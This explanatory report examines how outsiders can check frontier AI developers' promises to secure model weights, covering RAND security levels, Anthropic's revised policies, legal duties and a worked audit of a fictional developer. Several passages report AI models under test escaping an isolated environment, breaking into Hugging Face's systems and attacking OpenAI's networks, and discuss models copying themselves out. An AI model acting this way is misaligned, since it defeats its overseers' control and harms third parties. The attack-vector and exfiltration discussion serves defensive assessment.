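# How to verify frontier AI developers' claims about the security of their model weights

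## What model weights are and what it means to secure them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts with billions of near-random numbers and adjusts them step by step until the model does its job well. The resulting weights contain what the model has learned. They are stored as ordinary files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model.

Frontier AI developers (the companies whose models match or exceed the most capable of their day) publicly promise to protect their model weights, and some name the kinds of thieves they aim to keep out. Outsiders can rarely tell whether they succeed. A government or customer that wants to rely on such a promise has to work out what the developer has promised, and then what would count as evidence that the developer is keeping that promise.

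Developers have other secrets too, such as their training data and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed about thirty security and AI experts, gives the weights priority because they condense everything expensive about a model into one object. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Weights are also easier to guard than the other secrets. Many engineers need to know the architecture and can remember it, whereas the weights run to terabytes and most people who work with them never need to read out the whole file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), similarly contrasts research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and memories, with weights,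 which a developer can gather onto a few secured servers.

### Where the copies are

In practice, a developer keeps many copies of a model's weights. The training cluster (the thousands of linked chips on which the model learns) saves snapshots during training so that a crash doesn't lose weeks of work, and a late snapshot is nearly as good as the finished model. Researchers make copies to adapt and study. Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, must hold the weights in memory, and a popular service runs many such servers at once, perhaps in several data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies. Developers also keep backups in other locations.

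RAND identifies five settings where weights need protection: training, research, internal use by the developer's own staff, public use over the internet, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. It also lists extra, less secure copies of the weights as a separate route of attack. Because one such copy is enough to undo otherwise comprehensive security, RAND treats moving all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other security measures.

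Internal copies of a model may matter more than the public version. Developers use new models internally before they release them, and their researchers often test "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the released model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two ways in which internal copies could get out. An insider with privileged access could hand the weights to a foreign government, or a capable model could break out of its test environment and copy itself to a server that the developer doesn't control. Transformer reports no case of a model copying itself in this way. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under internal test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer's promise that "nobody unauthorised" can take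 the weights therefore has to cover software as well as people.

### What a thief gains

A developer that keeps its weights private controls every user's access to the model, so it can block requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on hardware they choose, where the developer can do none of these things.

Models whose developers deliberately publish the weights illustrate this most clearly. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, says of such a model that "those safeguards are gone". Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because training also teaches a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those too. Practitioners call one technique for this "abliteration", and a search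 for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. A thief is in the same technical position as someone who downloads an open model, but the stolen model is presumably one its developer thought too valuable or too dangerous to publish.

Running a stolen model costs much less than training one. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief would also need the model's architecture but might be able to infer it from the weights.

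The loss is also permanent. A company can change a stolen password so that it stops working, but it can't disable stolen weights. The developer can train a better model later, but it can't delete the old one from someone else's disks. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

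### Why the promises grow with the models

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. The safeguards include security, and developers usually commit to protecting a model's weights from theft by more capable attackers at each higher level of dangerous ability the model reaches.

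The reasoning is that the harm a theft can do depends on what the stolen model can do. Stealing a model that can only write passable essays costs its owner money, but stealing one that can help someone make a biological weapon can harm people who never had any dealings with the company. A more capable model is also more valuable to steal, so it should attract more skilled thieves.

The main reason not to apply the strongest protection from the start is the burden it imposes. RAND's scale grades a system from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest class of attacker it would probably stop. SL5 requires keeping weights on completely isolated networks and rethinking how data centres are built, and in 2024 RAND judged it out of reach for the time being. Even measures well below SL5 slow researchers down.

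That cost is also why an outsider might want more than the developer's word. A firm that guards only its own property can reasonably decide how much security to buy, but a developer securing its model weights spends money and works more slowly while other people carry much of the risk. RAND accepts that developers can't responsibly disclose everything about their defences, but argues that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company.

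### The parts of a security check

Avionics engineers use assurance cases, which are documented arguments, to convince sceptical outsiders that a system is safe. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* (Rhodes, Boland and colleagues, 2010) examines how assurance cases might be used for software. An assurance case starts with a *claim*, a testable statement about the system, such as that a cash machine does not allow unauthorised access to a bank account. The claim is divided into smaller and smaller claims until each can be supported directly by *evidence*. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

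For weights, the top-level claim might be that nobody can copy them without authorisation. The claims below it might be that the developer's inventory lists every copy, that only certain named people can reach any copy, and that no server can send out a file as large as the weights without triggering an alarm. The developer could sincerely believe all of these claims even if they were false.

Every claim also needs a *system boundary*, the list of machines, people and sites that the assessment covers. If a developer draws the boundary around its training cluster and leaves out the cloud company that serves the model to customers, an excellent result for the cluster doesn't show that the other copies are secure. The boundary also limits the period assessed. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* recounts how OpenAI gave researchers from two nonprofits,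 METR and Redwood Research, six days with limited records of the Hugging Face attack. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked the company's own internal networks more than once. The shared data did not cover the period of that incident, so the researchers did not evaluate it, and their report should not be read as a review of OpenAI's internal security.

The boundary contains the *controls*. A control is a single protective measure that an assessor can examine. It may be technical, such as encrypting the stored files, or organisational, such as requiring two people to approve every copy. The US government's catalogue of security controls is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and known to practitioners as SP 800-53. It sorts controls into twenty families, from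 access control to supply chain risk management.

The *assessor* is any outside party that examines the controls, such as an auditor, a testing firm or a government body. It gathers evidence from machine settings, access logs, staff interviews and trial attacks. Rhodes and colleagues say that evidence should ideally be objective, repeatable and traceable to its source. Traceability is important here because nearly all the evidence about a developer's security originates with the developer. They list how much evidence is enough as an open question. In practice, the decision is based on some mixture of test results and expert opinion.

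An assessor who has found a control must also check whether it works. Suppose a landlord fits the front door of a block of flats with a good lock and a spring that pulls the door shut. An inspector who visits on a Tuesday morning can confirm that the *design* is sound, but won't see that the residents wedge the door open on warm evenings. To judge *operating effectiveness*, meaning whether a control worked throughout a period, the inspector needs a record covering the whole summer or several unannounced visits.

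Compliance with the two-person rule for copying weights is also hard to verify. An assessor can read the rule quickly, but to find out whether staff followed it, for example when an engineer needed a copy during an overnight outage and the second approver was asleep, the assessor needs a log of every copy made that year and some reason to trust the log.

NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* asks assessors to determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended, and produce the desired outcome. A control can meet the first two conditions but not the third if an attacker gets in another way. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the draft of its manual for assessors, says that assessments are not about checklists or simple pass/fail results. For model weights, the desired outcome is that nobody steals them,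 which is much harder to observe than whether any single control works.

### Why "nobody can take them" resists proof

The claim that model weights are secure is negative, because it means that no attempt to steal them would succeed. A single theft would disprove it, but failed attempts can't prove it, however many there are. To prove it, an assessor would have to examine every way of stealing the weights. RAND lists 38 in nine groups, from unpatched software to bribery to an armed break-in, and assumes there are others unknown to security experts. Strong defenses against one group don't make up for a gap in the defenses against another. Some of the smaller claims are negative too. For example, "the inventory lists every copy" means that no other copy exists. A careful claim about weight security is therefore only that a system would probably stop a named class of attacker.

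Copying the weights also leaves the original file unchanged on the server, and the model keeps answering questions, so the developer may not notice the theft. A criminal who offers the weights for sale reveals the theft, but a government that quietly runs them in its own data centre may never do so. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

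Frontier model weights run to terabytes, which gives the defender one advantage against theft over a network. Sending a terabyte over a fully used one-gigabit-per-second link takes a little over two hours, and someone monitoring the traffic should notice. At one megabit per second, the transfer might pass for ordinary traffic, but it would take about three months. An insider who can carry a disk out of the building avoids both problems.

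A claim that no one has stolen the weights needs different evidence from a claim that no one could. Trial attacks and studies of the design help an assessor judge whether theft is possible. To judge whether it has happened, the assessor depends on logs and alarms, and a clean record is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain attacker took the weights last year. If the developer's monitoring would catch such a theft nine times in ten, a year without an alarm lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would catch only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%. (In general, if *p* is the initial chance and *d* is the chance of detection, the chance after a year without an alarm is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*).) A clean record is therefore the weakest evidence about the most capable attackers, who matter most,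 because they are the hardest to detect.

At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and for an account of their defences. Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report on the letters, that OpenAI and Anthropic have described many cases of Chinese companies training their own models on the outputs of American ones, but that few cases of stolen weights have come to light. Training on outputs means sending many queries to a model, which the developer may spot if they pass through its own service. Stealing the weights file doesn't necessarily leave such a trail, so the small number of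 known thefts could mean either that thieves have seldom succeeded or that they have seldom been noticed.

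## Turning a developer's security promise into claims that can be checked

A developer's promise about its weights usually takes up a few lines of its safety framework, and those lines leave a lot open. In the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company undertook to make sure that, once its models became dangerous enough, it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Nobody can test that phrase as it stands. Anyone who has to judge it must first settle six things:

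- **Attacker:** whom does the developer promise to stop, and what access do they start with?
- **Asset:** which files count as the weights?
- **Boundary:** which machines, people and sites does the promise cover?
- **Period:** when does the promise take effect, and how long does it last?
- **Control:** which measures are supposed to stop this attacker?
- **Evidence:** what could an assessor look at, and what finding would show that the claim is false?

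### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic calls the package of safeguards behind that phrase ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). In 2024 it was unusually specific about which attackers it meant to stop: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets. It did not commit to stopping states that target Anthropic specifically, or the roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from undiscovered software flaws. A footnote also excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

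Anthropic expected to check its security measures through independent validation of its threat analysis, an audit of a sample of cases to see whether the controls had operated, and periodic attacks by independent red-teamers with a record in hacking competitions. It committed itself to "develop plans" for audits and to share the findings with its own management, but it did not promise published independent audits. Its chief executive and one other officer decided whether it had met the standard. If Anthropic could not meet the standard, even with stopgap measures, it would delete the weights.

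Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It narrowed the promise the same month. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The promise still covers theft by employees, but in practice only by those who have no legitimate way to reach the weights. Anthropic may still have controls against the excluded insiders and take a theft by one of them seriously, but such a theft wouldn't show that it had broken its promise.

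Anthropic's stated reason was that the danger at this level comes from many people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably bypasses a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. It also argued that so few employees could steal the weights that they added little to the risk. This argument is reasonable for an insider who quietly sells the weights to one buyer, but much less convincing for one who posts them online, because a single leak could give everyone the model without safeguards.

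Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the newest version it lists, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has two columns instead of one. In the first, Anthropic sets out its own plans, and says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. In the second, it recommends what the whole industry should do. Only the second column includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop most state attackers, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone, because if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Under the earlier version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research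 would have required at least protection against theft by states.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had found its capability thresholds harder to apply than expected, because it couldn't tell whether models that came close had crossed them. Governments had moved slowly. And the strongest security might be beyond any single company, since RAND had judged SL5 "currently not possible". That last reason supports the change less than it seems to, because RAND was talking about the level above the one that Anthropic now only recommends. Anthropic also points out that it could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Openly moving a target into a list of recommendations is more honest, but it still leaves outsiders with less to check.

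Anthropic commits to staying close to its recommendations in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "along the lines of" its recommendations. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own until, as far as it can tell, it at least matches their overall protection. To check whether Anthropic had kept either promise, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic knew about its competitors at the time.

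"Maintain or improve" has a different problem because it can't be checked without a starting point. In version 3.4, Anthropic doesn't repeat the list of attackers, and it describes the security part of ASL-3 as "a number of noteworthy security controls". The most useful public baseline is a list of planned controls Anthropic posted in October 2024. Nobody would have permanent, high-privilege access to the weights. Anyone who needed temporary access would have to confirm it with a hardware key, give a justification and get a colleague's approval. Staff computers would run only approved software, and fake weights files would serve as traps for intruders. An assessor could examine all of these controls, but Anthropic published them as non-binding plans, so a missing control wouldn't prove that Anthropic had broken its promise.

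Anthropic also leaves itself room to change its plans. It promises either to keep its safeguards as described in its periodic Risk Reports or to report noteworthy departures. About once a year, it will also commission an outside review to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its security works. In its public roadmap of October 2026, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Because the list isn't public, outsiders will be able to check little besides the date.

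### Other developers and the law

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and treats weight security as one of the elements. It lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which shows how quickly such comparisons go out of date. Anyone comparing promises should record the version of each.

The 2025 versions of the other large developers' frameworks differed most in how they described the attacker. Google DeepMind matched its capability thresholds to RAND levels and said its security would be "generally aligned" with them. xAI named a motivated non-state actor, which excludes states. Microsoft named cybercrime groups and insiders for models it rated high-risk. Meta promised to limit access and prevent theft, but for its most dangerous category only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta itself would presumably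 judge what was practicable. OpenAI listed controls for models it rated High, including regular third-party audits. It had not yet written a security standard for the next level, Critical, and said it would halt development of such a model until it had. An outsider would therefore need a later document to judge the security of a Critical model.

Lawmakers and regulators have started to require some of the missing detail. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign must set a "security goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code also covers assurance, with measures such as outside security reviews, trial attacks and bug bounties. METR's (2025) example framework, drawn mainly from the Code, covers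 security measures and their effectiveness under separate headings. This helps assessors, because developers tend to describe their measures at length and say little about how well they work.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, and developers may redact details to protect their cybersecurity. But they must follow the framework they publish, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. The privacy-software company Secure Privacy (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

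Anthropic meets this duty with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company says covers how it protects model weights. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. An outsider should read both, because a commitment may be legally enforceable only if it appears in the compliance framework.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer called Northmoor has finished a model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At one byte each, they fill one terabyte. Northmoor keeps the model on its own cluster and also rents servers from two cloud providers. Cloud A runs 200 servers that answer the public's requests. Cloud B runs 60 for business customers and stores a backup. Each server holds a full copy of the weights. Northmoor has 900 employees, 40 of whom can access the weights.

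In its safety framework, Northmoor promises to protect its frontier models "to SL3", RAND's level for a system that would probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. This is better than many real promises because it refers to a published scale. An assessor would still have to ask Northmoor questions before there was anything to check.

| Part | What "to SL3" leaves open | What Northmoor agrees to write down |
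|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Whether insiders include the cloud providers' staff | Criminal groups with no prior access; any one employee of Northmoor or of either cloud provider |
| Asset | Whether unfinished and altered copies count | The finished model, late training snapshots, versions without guardrails, and compressed copies |
| Boundary | Whether the promise covers rented machines | Northmoor's cluster, all 260 rented servers, the backup, and the system that installs software on them |
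| Period | When the promise starts and ends | All of 2026, including outages and holidays |
| Control | Which measures Northmoor relies on | Two people approve every copy; a daily limit on data leaving the boundary |
| Evidence | What would show the promise to be false | Any copy without two approvals; any test transfer that gets past the limit |

The list includes compressed copies because developers often store a model's parameters less precisely to make it cheaper to run. At half a byte per parameter, Northmoor's model takes up only 500 gigabytes and may work nearly as well. An alarm that goes off when a one-terabyte file leaves the network would miss this copy, and it would also miss the full model if a thief sent it out in ten pieces.

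A control that looks strict for one server may be weak across all the servers inside the boundary. Suppose Northmoor shows that no server can send more than one gigabyte a day to an unapproved address. A thief who controlled one server would need 1,000 days to copy out the whole terabyte. But the 260 rented servers run the same software, and a thief who found a flaw in it might control them all. By taking a different piece of the model from each, the thief could finish in four days. The assessor therefore has to ask whether the limit applies to each server or to all of them together, and whether both cloud providers enforce it. In the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to documenting how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment. Northmoor's assessor would want the same documentation from Cloud A and Cloud B.

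The evidence also has to fit the claim. Suppose Northmoor's staff made 1,200 copies of the weights in 2026. The assessor picks 60 at random and finds two approvals for each. If one copy in twenty had lacked an approval, the sample would have included at least one such copy more than 95% of the time, so the assessor can be fairly confident that staff usually followed the rule. But a thief needs only one copy, and if exactly one of the 1,200 lacked an approval, the sample had only a 5% chance of including it.

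Northmoor claimed that two people approve *every* copy, and a sample that size can't support such a claim. A computer could match every copy in the machine logs against the approval records. The assessor would then need to know whether the logs are complete. One way to test this is to have someone make a few copies by different routes, without telling the people who run the logs, and check whether all of them appear in the logs.

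The last step is to look for a theft that could succeed even if every one of Northmoor's claims were true. A burglar who steals the backup disks from Cloud B doesn't need anyone's approval and doesn't send anything over the network. Northmoor can then add a claim, for example that it encrypts the backup and keeps the key somewhere else, or it can say publicly that its promise doesn't cover burglary. Either way, outsiders will know more about what the promise covers.

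### Wording that resists checking

One way to test whether a promise can be checked is to imagine two competent assessors with complete access to the same evidence. If they could still disagree about whether the developer had kept the promise, the problem is its wording, which more access won't fix.

"Highly protected" fails this test because it doesn't refer to any scale. A promise to stop "most attackers" is weak because most people who try to break into a company aren't very good at it. A developer could stop 99% of them and still lose its weights to the first competent gang. Anthropic's 2024 wording was partly checkable because a list of attackers followed the phrase.

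"In line with SL4" refers to a scale but leaves open how far a developer may depart from it. One assessor might accept a system that lacks three of RAND's recommended measures if the developer had good substitutes, while another might not. Adding "roughly" leaves even more room for disagreement. The developer could fix this by naming the three measures it lacks, describing what it does instead, and stating that it has all the others. "Maintain or improve" becomes checkable if the developer gives an assessor a dated list of its current controls and records every later change. Even then, someone has to judge whether a new control is as good as the one it replaced.

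Developers have some good reasons to be vague. Anthropic redacts its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. This is a strong reason to keep the details of controls secret, since a thief would gain a lot from knowing what volume of traffic sets off which alarm. It is a weaker reason to be vague about which attackers, assets or period a promise covers. Naming the attackers a promise excludes gives them some information, but Anthropic published its exclusions in 2024 and 2025, so it evidently thought the risk was acceptable. A developer can also state what a promise covers while withholding sensitive details. Northmoor, for example, could say that its promise covers every site that holds the weights without publishing the addresses.

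Anthropic also argues that it can't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, because attackers adapt. It could still say which attackers the system would probably have stopped during the past year.

Anthropic says it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, and security staff who have to satisfy a list may keep an obsolete measure running instead of fixing something more urgent. Opinions about which controls are feasible can also change quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, but by October it was planning to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. A developer can remain free to change its controls if its public commitment specifies the attacker, asset, boundary and period, and it gives the current list of controls only to the assessor.

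A precise promise is also riskier for the developer, because it is easier to break, and under a law like SB 53 a broken promise can lead to a fine. Some developers may respond by promising less, but outsiders would probably lose little, because vague promises give them little to check. Outsiders could see Anthropic narrow its promise about insiders in May 2025 only because the earlier version was precise enough to compare with the new one. If Anthropic made a similar change to its "noteworthy security controls" today, outsiders would have to rely on Anthropic to consider the change noteworthy and report it.

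## Using the RAND security levels as an audit standard

Northmoor promised to protect its models "to SL3", but the promise is useful only if two assessors would agree on what SL3 means. RAND created the scale in 2024 so that developers and policymakers could discuss security in the same terms, but warned that its lists of measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Developers have cited the levels in their safety frameworks anyway, so an assessor needs to know where the levels came from and how far an audit can rely on them.

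### How RAND built the levels

RAND first sorted attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by the skill and resources behind them. Each class has all the capabilities of the classes below it. The same intelligence agency can appear in two classes, because its routine operations belong in OC4 and its few highest-priority ones in OC5.

Next, RAND sorted its 38 routes to the weights, which it calls attack vectors, into nine categories:

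- running unauthorised code
- stealing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- going around the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- eavesdropping and similar access to data or networks
- physical access
- supply chains
- recruiting or pressuring people

RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence of successful use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that weren't public.

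Experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies, then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND refined their scores through feedback and workshops. A score describes the chance that the most capable attackers in a class would succeed in a single operation using that vector against an average technology company with only basic security. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND calls the result a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average.

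Finally, RAND matched a security level to each class of attacker. It generally put a protective measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector the measure counters. For example, eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so measures against them aren't needed until SL4. RAND then adjusted the resulting lists of measures with its experts and added backup layers in case some controls failed. Each list, which RAND calls a benchmark, includes everything in the lists for lower levels.

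| Level | Attacks the system should probably stop | Examples from the 2024 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random (OC1) | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers; mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Several people must authorise sensitive access; staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent security layers |
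| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state attackers (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; very strict limits on suppliers; eight independent layers |

Confidential computing means processing data inside a protected part of a chip, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it.

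RAND also defines its highest level, SL5, less firmly than the others. It defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. An auditor who certified SL5 under this definition would be confirming only that it is plausible to claim the system can thwart its attackers.

### Why the levels are hard to audit

An outcome-based standard specifies a result, such as a house surviving a strong earthquake. A control-based standard lists measures that inspectors can check, such as steel rods of a certain thickness in the walls. RAND's levels combine the two, since SL3 is defined by an outcome but its benchmark is a list of measures. A developer that claims SL3 could mean that it achieves the outcome or that it has implemented the measures, and one could be true without the other. RAND acknowledges that an organisation can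 follow a flexible framework and remain insecure, and that a prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its own needs.

The outcome is hard to check partly because "likely" has no numerical definition. Suppose a system stops nine out of ten operations by criminal groups, and ten groups attack it independently in a year. The chance that at least one steals the weights is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two assessors could agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the developer had reached SL3, because the system would probably stop any one operation but probably not all ten.

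The expert scores assume a victim with roughly SL1 security, so they show which attacks a developer should prepare for, but not how often those attacks would fail against a system with every SL3 measure. For that, an assessor has to rely on the judgement of the people who helped RAND write the benchmarks. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, calls the benchmarks "preliminary" and says they "roughly achieve" each level.

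Some of the measures also take a lot of judgement to check. For example, SL3 requires two independent security layers. If each layer stops nine in ten thieves and their failures are unrelated, only one thief in a hundred gets through. But if both layers trust the same login system, a thief who takes over that system may get past both. An assessor therefore learns little from counting the layers without also checking what they share.

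RAND suggests using the benchmarks more modestly, to identify developers whose security "consistently falls short" of what experts would expect at a level, as opposed to those that reach the same goal in a slightly different way. This makes the benchmarks better at exposing false claims than at confirming true ones. They also make weak promises easier to spot. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, objected that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo could point out from the definition of SL2 alone that it wouldn't protect those models from crime syndicates or insiders.

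Even a true SL3 claim covers only theft of the weights. It doesn't cover research know-how, for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed a separate scale with five levels and 44 attack vectors. It also doesn't cover secret changes to the weights, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later), so it offers little reassurance to a customer who mainly fears a sabotaged model. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes voluntary standards to protect against such tampering, with tiers aimed at the same attackers as SL4 and SL5.

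### The control lists of 2026

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) replaces the short benchmark for that level with 262 controls. RAND adapted them from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to counter 31 attack vectors it considers highly feasible, and designed them so that a developer could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. The number of vectors is close to what one would expect from the 2024 scores, which put 30 of the original 38 within reach of OC3 or below.

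An assessor can start from NIST's manual for assessors wherever RAND has stayed close to the original NIST controls. RAND's summary doesn't set out a method for grading a developer that has most of the controls. It also doesn't provide a way to test whether all 262 together would stop a syndicate, so a developer could pass on every control without that being tested.

In its 2024 benchmark for SL3, RAND included the future adoption of measures from Level 3 of CMMC, the US military's cybersecurity programme for contractors. Contractors need a government assessment to get Level 3 certification, according to Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*. But RAND listed the measures and not the certification, so a developer could adopt them without an outside assessment.

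The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators, is writing its own standard for SL5, the top of the scale. It wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls in ten families. The Task Force published the first version in March and updated it in June.

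Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the March version as an overlay on SP 800-53. They quote NIST controls, add guidance for AI developers, and specify some of the details that NIST leaves to each organisation. For example, one NIST control requires two people to authorise certain actions but lets the organisation decide which. The overlay emphasises actions involving protected models or their encryption keys. For any operation on the weights, it also requires one of the two people to have passed the developer's strictest vetting.

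Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated systems that run only tested and cryptographically signed software. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights inside even if everything else fails. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites.

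SL5 has 43 controls, compared with 262 for SL3, because Thiergart and colleagues cover only what developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They say that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which they plan to map in later versions. They also leave for later the defences aimed specifically at a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems. A developer that met all 43 controls would therefore not have reached SL5.

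The standard also provides little for outside assessment. Its ten families omit NIST's families on assessing and authorising systems and on audit logs. For secure buildings, Thiergart and colleagues adapt the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, but have the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit them. An outsider must therefore rely on the developer's word that the building meets the standard. The developer also chooses many of the details, so two developers could both comply with the two-person control while requiring a second person for quite different actions.

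Neither list is for SL4, the level Anthropic recommends to the industry. An assessor judging an SL4 claim would have to rely on the 2024 benchmark, about which the experts already disagreed deeply.

### One attack vector at Northmoor

Suppose a criminal gang offers $2 million for the weights to one of the 40 Northmoor employees who have access to them. RAND lists this attack vector as "bribes and cooperation".

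The assessor finds a gap in Northmoor's promise before examining any controls. Northmoor agreed to stop criminal groups with no prior access and any employee acting alone. This leaves out a criminal group that has its own tools and bribes an employee for access. Northmoor agrees that its SL3 claim covers this combination, and points to four controls from SP 800-53.

| Control | What Northmoor does | Evidence | What a failure would mean |
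|---|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation, AC-3(2) | A second person approves every copy | Copy logs matched to approvals; test requests with false reasons | The employee can make a copy alone |
| Authorised software, CM-7(5) | Machines holding the weights run only approved programs | The approved list; attempts to run other programs | The employee can run the gang's copying tool and skip the approval step |
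| Information flow enforcement, AC-4 | One daily limit covers all data leaving the boundary | Settings at every site; a test transfer split across many servers | The copy can leave over the network |
| Insider threat programme, PM-12 | Security, legal and personnel staff pool warning signs and can suspend access | Past cases, and the time from each warning to suspension | Northmoor may learn of the bribe only after the theft |

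A control can fail without refuting the SL3 claim. If the assessor finds one copy made without a second approval, Northmoor's claim that two people approve every copy is false. The SL3 claim is weaker, but it may still be true if the employee couldn't have got that copy out. The SL3 claim fails if the assessor can trace a complete route that an ordinary gang and one employee could probably follow, even if nobody has ever used it. For example, the employee might get a careless colleague to approve the copy, save it to a portable disk and walk out. The daily limit on network traffic wouldn't prevent this, and the insider programme might not detect anything unusual.

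The assessor should report the results for each approver, because an average can hide a route that a thief could use. Suppose the assessor arranges 30 test requests with false reasons, and the approvers refuse 27, or 90%. If the same manager approved the other three, a bribed employee who knows the office will ask that manager.

The assessor also asks who can turn the controls off. If one administrator runs both the approval system and the traffic limit, the gang only has to bribe the administrator. Northmoor's two layers would then not meet the SL3 benchmark's requirement that they be independent.

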